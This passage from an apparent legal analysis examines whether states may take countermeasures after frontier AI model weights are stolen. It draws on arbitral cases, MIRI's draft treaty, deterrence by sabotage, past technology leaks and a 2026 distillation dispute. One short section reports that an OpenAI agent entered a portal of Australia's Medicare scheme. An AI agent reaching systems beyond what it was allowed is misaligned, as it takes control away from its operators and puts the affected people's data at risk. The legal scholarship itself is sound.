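The second, the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*, ended differently. Hungary stopped work in 1989 on the Danube dams it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia then built a substitute, called Variant C, on its own territory and used it in October 1992 to divert most of the river. Slovakia, which took over the project when Czechoslovakia split up, argued that the diversion could at least count as a countermeasure, but the court rejected that argument in 1997.

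| Test | *Air Services* | *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* |
|---|---|---|
| Prior breach by the target | Assumed for this question; the tribunal separately ruled for the United States on the change of planes, by two votes to one | Met, because Hungary had no right to stop work |
| Call to comply and offer to negotiate | Met; the United States also offered a quick arbitration | Call met; Czechoslovakia had asked Hungary many times to resume |
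| Proportionality | Met, though only by rough estimate | Failed |
| Reversibility | Not discussed, but flights could have resumed | Left undecided |
| No force | Not in issue | Not in issue |
| End of the measure | The right to start new measures lapses once a tribunal can protect the parties | Not reached |

### A breach that B can prove

B may take countermeasures only if A has actually committed a breach. An honest belief that it has is not enough. The commission's commentary says that a state which misjudges the situation may itself be responsible. It rejects the reading that B can be its own judge, which the tribunal's remark in *Air Services* that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" seems to support.

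Suppose B withdraws A's tariff cut on day 91 because its intelligence service reports that the two audit findings are still open. A tribunal later learns that the laboratory had fixed both on day 85 and that the auditors were slow to record the fixes. B has broken the trade agreement without an excuse. It must restore the tariff cut and compensate A, and A could take countermeasures against B in the meantime. B would run much less risk if it waited for the treaty body's engineers to confirm a missed deadline.

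The risk is greatest under present law because, without a binding treaty, B would have to rely on the disputed customary duty of due diligence. The United States has itself questioned that duty, so it would be in a particularly awkward position if it took countermeasures against another host state.

B may take countermeasures to press A to close the findings and pay what it owes, but not to punish A for having been careless. If A has fixed its laboratory but refuses to pay, B can still take countermeasures to obtain payment. If A has fixed its laboratory and paid, and refuses only to apologise, countermeasures are highly unlikely to be justified, according to the commentary.

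### Warning, negotiation and urgency

Article 52 requires B to call on A to comply, notify A of its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. B can do all this in a single letter, and earlier correspondence about the audit findings may already count as the call to comply. B can take countermeasures while talks continue. The *Air Services* tribunal refused to lay down a rule against this, though it cautioned that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

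B may skip the warning if it would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure. A could move its money out of B's banks within hours of receiving a letter, so Article 52 allows urgent measures to preserve B's rights, such as a temporary freeze. Some governments want a wider exception for cyber operations. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, said that Britain did not accept that it must always give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion, because notice could expose sensitive capabilities. B might rely on that argument, but a secret operation puts little pressure on A if A does not know what B wants or that B was responsible.

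### How much is proportionate

Under Article 51 a countermeasure must be commensurate with B's injury, taking into account the gravity of A's breach and the rights involved, so comparing losses is not enough. In *Air Services* the American halt would probably have hurt the French airline more than France's objection had hurt Pan American. The tribunal also considered the principle at stake, since the United States had similar agreements with many other countries, and found the response not clearly disproportionate. Paul Reuter, one of the three arbitrators, accepted the legal reasoning but had "serious doubts" about the result.

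The ICJ took a similarly broad view in the Danube case but reached the opposite result. Hungary's refusal to build its part of the dams was a serious breach. But Czechoslovakia had responded by taking control of a shared river, which deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water and continued to affect the ecology of the riverbank. The court held that Czechoslovakia could build Variant C, the works for diverting the river, as long as this did not settle the final outcome, but could not carry out the diversion itself.

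B's realistic loss is at most $600 million, so a measure that costs A around that amount would be defensible. B could argue that a somewhat costlier measure is justified because keeping frontier models secure matters to every party. But it could hardly justify closing A's banks or stopping its food imports over two unresolved findings, even if A could end the hardship in a day by fixing them.

### When countermeasures must stop

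B should choose measures that it can undo, but only as far as possible, because some effects are permanent. The commentary gives the example of suspending a duty to notify another state of an activity, because a notice is worthless once the activity is over. The notifications that the United States withheld from Russia under New START were largely of this kind. Deliberately causing irreparable damage, however, may amount to punishment.

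B must end its countermeasures once A has stopped the breach and made full reparation. B must suspend them earlier if the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. Filing a case does not by itself oblige B to stop. The tribunal must also exist and be able to act, so B may continue if A has agreed to arbitration but the parties have not yet appointed the arbitrators. If B suspends its countermeasures and A then boycotts the proceedings, B may resume them.

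The wording of the weight-security duty affects when B must suspend its countermeasures. If A promised only to prevent theft, its breach arguably ceased when C finished copying the file. B would then have to suspend its countermeasures as soon as a court had the case, even if A had neither repaired the laboratory nor paid. If A promised to close audit findings by a deadline, B could continue its countermeasures until A made the repairs, even with the case before a court. A complaint to a council of governments would not require B to suspend them, because the commentary excludes political bodies such as the Security Council. A treaty could provide otherwise, or rule out countermeasures altogether, as European Union law does between member states.

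Article 50 also lists duties that countermeasures may not breach. B may not threaten or use force, violate fundamental human rights or humanitarian rules against reprisals, or break any other peremptory norm (a rule from which states cannot depart even by agreement). It must respect A's diplomats and embassies, so it could expel A's ambassador but not search the embassy's computers for evidence of the theft. It must also follow any dispute settlement procedure that applies between the two states.

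### Withholding a trade benefit

Suppose B has agreed to admit servers from A without its usual 10 per cent duty, and A sells B servers worth $3 billion a year. Restoring the duty would cost about $300 million a year, some of which B's own buyers would bear. After two years the total would equal B's $600 million loss. The duty would not count towards the compensation A owes B, but the comparison suggests that the measure is proportionate. B could also remove the duty again in a day. Of the measures considered here, this one most easily meets the requirements for a countermeasure.

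Withholding a benefit as a countermeasure fails if state B owes that benefit under its World Trade Organization commitments, because WTO members must follow the organization's own procedure and get authorisation before suspending trade concessions. B should therefore look for a benefit to withhold under another agreement, and check whether that agreement also has an exclusive procedure.

B's lawyers would also have to consider whether companies from A that have invested in B might bring claims over a countermeasure. In 2002 Mexico taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, and it defended the tax as a countermeasure against what it said were American breaches of the North American free trade agreement. In 2007 one tribunal, in a claim by Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle, found that Mexico had not adopted the tax to induce American compliance and that the tax was disproportionate.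 In 2008 another, in a claim by Corn Products International, held that the agreement gave investors rights of their own, which a countermeasure against the United States could not remove. The second tribunal also had no jurisdiction to decide whether the United States had broken the agreement, so Mexico could not prove the breach it needed for its defence. Mexico had to pay the companies tens of millions of dollars. A tariff on servers made in A carries less of this risk than a tax aimed at factories or data centres that A's companies own in B.

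### Freezing state assets

If A's central bank keeps $5 billion in B, B could block $600 million of it. A freeze may breach several obligations, including those to respect A's immunity and any agreement on the free movement of payments, but the commentary accepts that one countermeasure can affect several. Some lawyers think that immunity protects central bank money only from courts. If so, a government's freeze might not breach it, but B would do better not to rely on that argument.

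A limited freeze should be a lawful countermeasure. B can release the money with interest when A complies, and can impose the freeze before warning A. Freezing the full $5 billion would be hard to justify, as would a freeze that stopped A from paying for medicines. B must not freeze embassy accounts. It should not freeze the laboratory's money either, because the laboratory is a private company and A's government committed the breach.

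Confiscation is different. If B transferred the $600 million to its own treasury, it would be taking compensation that no court had awarded, and A could not get the money back by complying. B might be able to call the transfer a set-off against A's debt, but A would dispute both the debt and its size. B should wait for a judgment or a settlement before taking the money.

### Deleting the copies

Suppose investigators find that criminals are running the stolen model on a server in state A, whose government does nothing. State B considers a cyber operation to delete the model. Entering computers in another country without permission may violate that country's sovereignty, though Britain, for one, doubts that a separate rule on this exists. The law of countermeasures could in principle excuse the operation if it stayed below the level of force.

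B would face two difficulties in defending deletion as a countermeasure. First, countermeasures are meant to make A act, but B would be doing A's work itself. Some experts accept this when a state has failed to stop harmful activity from its territory, but the text of Article 49 fits measures that put pressure on A better than measures that replace A's efforts. Second, deletion is permanent. B could reply that A had no right to have the criminals' copy on its territory, so nothing lawful was lost. That reply is reasonable for the stolen file, but it would not justify deleting a hospital's records on the same server. Temporarily interrupting the criminals' access would be easier to defend than deletion, and a request to A's police would be better than either.

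Deleting the developer's original model would not work, because it would leave every stolen copy intact and destroy property the developer is entitled to keep.

The location of the copies usually rules out the operation anyway. A countermeasure excuses B only towards the state that committed the breach. If another copy is in a data centre in state E, which has done nothing wrong, A's neglect gives B no right to enter E's computers. B may harm E's interests indirectly, for example when tariffs on A reduce the sales of a supplier in E, but it may not break an obligation it owes to E. To act in E, B needs E's consent or a breach by E. Even C, which ordered the theft, is not necessarily a lawful target, because the espionage alone may not have been a breach. B would have to show that C had broken some other rule, for instance by directing the attacks on B's hospitals.

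The same limit prevents B from neglecting the security of its own laboratories as a countermeasure. B owes all the treaty's parties a duty to guard those laboratories, and A's breach would not excuse B from its duty to D.

Necessity, under Article 25, is a separate and narrower plea that does not require a breach by the other state. B could invoke it against E only if deleting the copy were the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and only if this did not seriously harm an essential interest of E or of the international community. B must not have contributed to the danger, and necessity can never excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. Hungary pleaded necessity to justify stopping the Danube works. The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but found that the dangers were uncertain and not imminent,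 that Hungary had alternatives, such as treating the river water for Budapest, and that it had helped cause the situation. Hungary itself conceded that it would still owe compensation if the plea succeeded. B might satisfy these conditions if criminals were hours from using E's server to shut down hospitals and nobody in E responded to its calls, but not if it had only a general fear of what someone might do with the weights.

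### Can uninjured states join in?

D may demand that A stop the breach and compensate B. One of the main unsettled questions in this field is whether D may break its own obligations to A to enforce that demand. The International Law Commission's 2000 draft would have let uninjured states take such countermeasures at an injured state's request. Several governments objected, and the commission replaced the provision with Article 54, which preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures". The commission chose that phrase over "countermeasures" to avoid taking a side.

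The practice it reviewed was limited. After Argentina took control of part of the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain asked others for help, and European Community members, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with Argentina. In 1986 the United States barred South African Airways flights immediately, contrary to its aviation agreement with South Africa. In 1998 Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their aviation agreement required, then banned the flights at once, saying that President Slobodan Milošević had forfeited the right to notice. Yugoslavia called the European measures unlawful. In other cases, governments avoided the question by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, as the Netherlands did when it suspended aid it owed Suriname in 1982.

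The clearest judicial statement is against D. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ said that the acts the United States accused Nicaragua of could justify proportionate countermeasures only by the victims, El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, not by the United States. Supporters of countermeasures by D reply that the case was about armed intervention, and that the court has since recognised more duties that states owe to everyone. But recognition that D may complain of a breach, as in the climate opinion, does not establish a right to take countermeasures.

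Governments have given conflicting answers in their published positions on cyber operations:

- Estonia said in 2019 that uninjured states may take countermeasures to support the state that an operation has directly harmed.
- France ruled out collective countermeasures in the same year.
- Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough practice or legal conviction to support them, but accepted that a state may help the injured state at its request.
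- Ireland in 2023 accepted them in limited circumstances, particularly after violations of peremptory norms, and Costa Rica took a broader view in their favour.

A UN working group on cyber security finished in July 2025 without settling the question, and no international court appears to have ruled on it as of December 2026.

Meanwhile, the practice has grown greatly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments that were not themselves under attack froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In December 2025 the European Union made its part of the freeze indefinite, but its leaders chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine rather than lend it the frozen money, partly because Belgium, which holds most of that money, feared legal and financial liability. The freeze is strong evidence that many states will act together in an extreme case. It is weaker evidence about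 the law than its size suggests, because few of these governments described it as a countermeasure, and because Russia's invasion violated one of the most basic rules of international law, a far more serious breach than neglecting two audit findings.

D's safest course is the one Canada describes, in which D could lend B investigators or help it identify the stolen model's output while B took any countermeasures in its own name. A weight-security treaty could let D do more by listing the benefits that uninjured parties may withhold and requiring B to request the withholding first. A would then have agreed to this in advance, so D would not need to rely on Article 54.

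### Sabotage and military action in MIRI's draft

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty would permit actions far beyond anything B could do as a countermeasure. In the version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, any party may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. These may include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A state taking them must do so as a last resort, keep them necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians and publish its reasons. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The treaty's council reviews the action only afterwards.

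A's two audit findings fall outside the draft, but C's later use of the stolen model might trigger Article XII. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as "post-training", and bans it above 10²³ computing operations. If C's further training exceeded that limit, any party could attack C's data centre. Article XII would probably not apply if C only ran the model against B.

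Because Article 50 excludes force from countermeasures, an attack would need some other legal basis. Suriname tried to justify a threat of force as a countermeasure in a maritime dispute, and in 2007 the tribunal in *Guyana v. Suriname* applied this exclusion. MIRI's draft relies instead on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

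Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many states accept that a government may also act when an attack is imminent, but training an AI model is not an armed attack, and its builders may have no plan to attack anyone. MIRI argues that superintelligence would endanger everyone once it existed, so waiting for an attack would be too late. Israel made a similar argument in 1981 after bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor before the reactor could contribute to a weapon, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Israel and the United States also claimed self-defence for their attacks on Iran in June 2025, and many international lawyers rejected the claim. Governments may well risk such strikes again, but these cases do not establish a right to carry them out.

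The draft also makes it much easier to provide evidence of a threat. It presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Its limit for a new training run is 10²⁴ operations, which training runs for current frontier models exceed many times over. A state outside the treaty could therefore become a target by training an ordinary commercial model of today's size.

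### Could consent cure the conflict?

Parties to MIRI's draft would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. Consent can make some foreign military activity lawful, as when a government invites troops onto its territory, but the government must normally still consent when the troops arrive. Under Article XII, the target government would be resisting the attack, and its only consent would be its earlier signature of the agreement.

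Cyprus shows the risk of such clauses. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey reserved the right to take action to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974, after a Greek-backed coup. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, and states still dispute whether the clause ever covered force. Article XII would face two further difficulties. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and most lawyers regard at least the ban on aggression as such a norm.

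Consent could work for narrower measures. A state might agree to let inspectors seal its chips at a declared site after a finding, with its own officials present. It might also agree to let other parties remotely interrupt a prohibited training run, provided they destroy nothing physical and it can withdraw consent by leaving the treaty. The state would still have to trust the other parties not to use that access for spying.

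None of this helps against non-parties, because a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not accepted it, and two governments cannot authorise each other to attack a third. The draft nevertheless applies Article XII to non-parties, including former parties that have completed the twelve-month withdrawal procedure. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force against a threat to peace, but any permanent member could veto that.

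MIRI acknowledges on the website that the drafters are "not well-versed in international law" and expects experts to revise the text. In their longer proposal, Scher and colleagues describe a gradual approach in which countries try diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans before disrupting a project. The early stages need little change, since most such sanctions break no obligation. Disrupting a project raises the same legal problem as Article XII.

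### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that major powers may soon be unable to pursue dominance through AI because their rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could escalate from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Governments that expect this may hold back their most destabilising projects.

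The three answer the objection that they are advocating attacks by saying that they are analysing a dynamic that may arise anyway, as Cold War strategists did with nuclear weapons, and suggesting how to keep it stable. That fairly describes much strategic writing, but it does not change the legal position of a government that adopts the strategy. No general rule currently forbids a state to train a powerful model. Sabotage that violated that state's rights would therefore fail the first requirement for a countermeasure, which is a prior breach by the target state. Covert sabotage would also involve no notice or offer to negotiate. Article 50 rules out threatening force as well as using it, so a government that openly threatened an attack could face a legal problem even if it never carried out the attack.

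Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect analogy for mutual malfunction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an armed attack, when it has at least a right of self-defence, whereas under mutual malfunction a state threatens to strike because its rival is developing AI. A treaty limiting AI training would slightly strengthen the legal case for a response, because exceeding the limit would be a breach. Another party could then take temporary, non-forcible measures after giving notice, but destroying a data centre would still be unlawful.

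Critics worry more about stability than legality. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a world of mutual sabotage threats would probably be safer than an arms race and might be the default outcome, but warns that a country could still build a dangerous system. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja maintained that deterrence was the best option. That may be right if governments cannot agree on anything else, but deterrence leaves each government to decide alone when a rival's project has gone too far.

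*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A weight-security treaty would push laboratories towards that kind of resistance, since many defences against the theft of a model also work against sabotage. Governments that relied on mutual sabotage would therefore have a reason to oppose the strictest security standards, or at least to hope that their rivals failed to meet them.

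## What major powers have done after technology leaks

No government appears to have made a public claim over stolen frontier weights, so B's position has no direct precedent. But governments have responded to leaks of machine tools, centrifuge designs and hacking tools. These cases can be compared by what leaked, whether there was a binding duty to guard it, whom the response targeted, which measures governments took, and what changed.

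### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba Corporation, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could cut along nine axes, precisely enough to shape large propellers for quieter submarines. The trading arm of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them.

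Japan and most NATO members coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris. Its lists restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, including machine tools that could work along more than two axes at once. CoCom had no founding treaty, so its members treated the lists as political commitments and each implemented them through its own law. Toshiba Machine evaded the Japanese controls by describing a simpler two-axis model in its licence application. By 1984 the restricted machines were running in a Leningrad shipyard.

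A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and investigated properly only after American officials returned with more evidence. If Japan had owed the United States a binding duty of diligence, this neglected warning would have supported an American claim much as the two audit findings support B's.

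After the affair became public in 1987, the Senate voted 92 to 5 on 30 June to ban all imports from both industrial groups for two to five years. The chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation resigned the next day, and several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. American manufacturers that bought Toshiba's components then lobbied against the ban. The Reagan administration also opposed the ban because it wanted Japan and Norway to cooperate on export controls.

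The final sanctions, in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988, were much milder. For three years Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company could not sell to the US government or export to the United States. The two parent companies lost only their government contracts, with exceptions for military supplies the Pentagon needed. Toshiba Corporation could still sell computers and televisions to American consumers.

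In June 1987 the House voted almost unanimously to have the Secretary of State open talks with Japan and Norway on compensation for the damage to American security. Neither government appears to have paid anything. Although the two governments' failures had partly caused the dispute, the 1988 Act directed compensation claims for future violations at companies. It let the Attorney General sue the offending company and its owners in an American court for the cost of restoring US military preparedness.

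An international claim would have been hard to prove anyway. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived, and John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union until 1985, had revealed how well the US Navy could hear them. Norwegian police also found that companies from other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union comparable machines. Some in Washington put the cost of regaining the lost advantage at $30 billion, but a tribunal would have asked how much of that the United States would have needed to spend even without the Toshiba sale.

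The affair changed the law in both Japan and Norway. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, then raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three. In March 1988 a Tokyo court imposed light punishments under the old law, giving two former managers suspended sentences and fining Toshiba Machine two million yen, about $16,000, or a thousandth of the price of the machines. Norway passed a new export control act in December 1987.

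Japan and Norway had largely finished their reforms before the American sanctions took effect in December 1988, which suggests that the threat of sanctions mattered more than the sanctions themselves. It is hard to say how much the two countries would have reformed without that threat.

### A.Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up. He left in 1975 with designs for Urenco's centrifuges and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

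The original theft is a rare case in which a binding duty existed. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, the three Urenco governments had agreed to follow common security procedures for the centrifuge technology. Dutch authorities had reason to suspect Khan before he left. Yet neither Britain nor West Germany is known to have brought a claim against the Netherlands. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not properly served the summons.

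Khan later sold technology from Pakistan's own weapons programme. In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, saying he had acted without his government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest until 2009 but never let foreign investigators question him.

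A state is normally responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders, so Musharraf's account would not necessarily have protected Pakistan. The larger difficulty was finding a duty that Pakistan had broken, because it had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and no general treaty then obliged it to keep centrifuge designs from leaking.

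The United States had strong reasons not to look for such a duty. It needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and in Afghanistan, and pressing Musharraf too hard might have weakened his control over a nuclear-armed state. In June 2004, four months after Khan's confession, it made Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that eases access to American military equipment. It also went ahead with a $3 billion aid programme. In January 2009 it sanctioned 13 people and three companies connected with the network. It had sanctioned Khan's state-run laboratory in 2003, but over a missile deal with North Korea.

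The United States had treated Pakistan more harshly for buying nuclear technology than it did after the leak. In 1979 it cut off most aid because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant, then restored the aid after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In both periods, American policy depended more on the war in Afghanistan than on how serious Pakistan's actions were.

The main legal result was resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in April 2004. It requires every state to prevent non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to secure and control related materials. Pakistan passed a new export control law that September. In 2005 it also lent the IAEA centrifuge parts, which helped the agency trace uranium particles in Iran. Pakistan might have withheld those parts if it had expected a compensation claim.

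### When the tools leaked from the United States

A 2017 leak resembles the hypothetical case even more closely. That April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May, hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers for ransom. Britain's National Health Service cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and the British government later estimated the cost at £92 million. In June, NotPetya, another program that used EternalBlue, spread from Ukraine and caused damage that the White House put at around $10 billion.

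In this case an American agency had apparently lost dangerous software, and criminals or hostile states had used it against hospitals in Britain, an American ally. Britain still made no claim against the United States. It joined Washington in blaming North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, and the United States later charged and sanctioned a North Korean programmer.

Britain would have had a weak case. No treaty obliged the United States to guard such tools, and Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months before the attack, apparently after a warning from the NSA. Many British hospitals had not installed it, so a tribunal might have reduced any award on the ground of contributory negligence. Britain also relies heavily on American intelligence, as B might rely on A's laboratories. The most visible change came in the United States, where the White House published in November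 2017 the rules by which its agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use.

### Why nobody claimed for Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 is a useful comparison, although it leaked no technology, because a state's failure caused obvious damage abroad and several injured states considered bringing a claim. Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep on almost 10,000 farms, the last of them until 2012. West Germany and Sweden paid large sums to farmers whose produce they barred from sale.

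The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the treaties on civil liability for nuclear accidents when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Sweden's government said it had no treaty to base a claim on and that customary law would raise complicated questions. It preferred to work on preventing another accident. Britain and West Germany reserved the right to claim but never did.

The Soviet government rejected liability and argued that some foreign governments had taken needless precautions. The claimants would have found that argument hard to answer, because much of their loss came from their own restrictions on food, and doses outside the Soviet Union were mostly low. They also could not have taken the Soviet Union to court without its consent. Most of the possible claimants ran nuclear power stations, so they may not have wanted to set a precedent that a neighbour could later use against them. A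 government that hosts an AI laboratory would have a similar reason not to bring a claim against A.

After the Chernobyl accident, the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union and its Eastern European neighbours for a few weeks. The focus then shifted to safety, and Western governments eventually helped pay for the steel arch, costing roughly €1.5 billion, that now covers the destroyed reactor.

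### The distillation dispute of 2026

The largest recent dispute over AI technology concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a typical small example. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Chinese model. Distillation can transfer selected skills but not a model's full capabilities.

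In distillation, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the other side gets only what a customer would get, though it may use false accounts to do so. Distillation therefore involves no failure to guard the weights, and even perfect security around them would not prevent it. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, treats distillation separately from cyber intrusions and theft by insiders, and warns that Chinese progress does not depend on theft alone. The United States hosts the models that Chinese companies allegedly distilled, so a duty to secure those models' weights would bind the United States, whose complaint is about the companies' alleged conduct.

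American companies made the first detailed accusations. In February, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web.

The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns". As Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out, the administration committed mostly to sharing information with American developers and helping them improve their defences. It promised only to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. On 22 April, a House committee had approved a bill that would require the government to list companies responsible for such campaigns and allow, but not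 require, the president to freeze their assets. The State Department also reportedly sent Beijing a formal message, the closest thing to a state-to-state complaint in this part of the dispute.

At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting in cases of theft but made no firm commitment, according to a US official cited by Reuters.

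On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model and of using banned Nvidia chips, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote the next day that if distillation crossed into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Companies on the Entity List need a licence to buy American technology. Analysts told Reuters that sanctions could provoke retaliation and endanger the planned US-China dialogue on AI. Beijing was already considering restricting foreigners' access to Chinese models.

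China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July by demanding an end to "smearing and sanction threats". Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. Moonshot denied that its gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

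In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published their own account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by buying access through grey-market intermediaries called "transfer stations". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, data and model design.

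The agencies say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness falls well short of what a claim against China would require, because knowing about private conduct does not make it the state's own. Knowledge could matter if China had a duty to stop its companies from distilling foreign models, but no treaty imposes one. Reuters notes that distillation itself is not illegal, although it may breach a developer's terms of use. The advisory's three immediate recommendations are that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, alter their responses to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another.

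### The sanctions that followed

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned any company for distillation. According to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List on other grounds by June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found no listing over distillation as of mid-October.

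The United States did punish companies over a more conventional theft. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of secrets about its AI infrastructure while working with two companies in China. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned his start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four other Chinese companies. One was MiraclePlus, an incubator that the department said had bought shares in the start-up. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, which also reports that the sanctions may freeze assets and restrict banking. China's commerce ministry said it would take "necessary measures" but did not name any, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

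The US government first used the law behind these sanctions, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in February 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). An employee of an American defence contractor had stolen eight hacking tools for flaws that had no fix. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes the sanctioned Russian broker, Operation Zero, as openly advertising such tools to customers that include the Russian government. The sanctions applied to the broker, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, not to the Russian government. The United States could use the same law against a company that bought stolen weights, without proving that any state had broken international law.

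Washington also restricted access to computing power. In November it put a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List, citing a risk of chip smuggling. Alibaba disputes this, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*. The rule on renting American chips abroad took effect the same month. Neither measure was formally a penalty for distillation, though both affect companies that the September advisory accused.

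The developers' own defences may have had the quickest effect. Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5 partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The chip rule could push the release into 2027. These claims come from anonymous sources, and Z.AI did not immediately comment. If these claims are true, companies slowed a rival by changing their own products before the government had sanctioned anyone for distillation.

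### The Medicare incident

In 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but no model weights leaked. Australia could pursue OpenAI under Australian law, while a claim against the United States would have to rely on the disputed customary duty of due diligence. It remains unconfirmed whether the Australian government raised the matter only with the company or also with Washington, so the incident is not evidence of how governments choose between the two.

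### Do powers leave the host state alone?

| Case | What leaked | Binding duty to guard it | Target of the response | Main measures | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Radiation | Arguable under customary law | Food exporters in the region | Brief import ban | New safety and notification rules |
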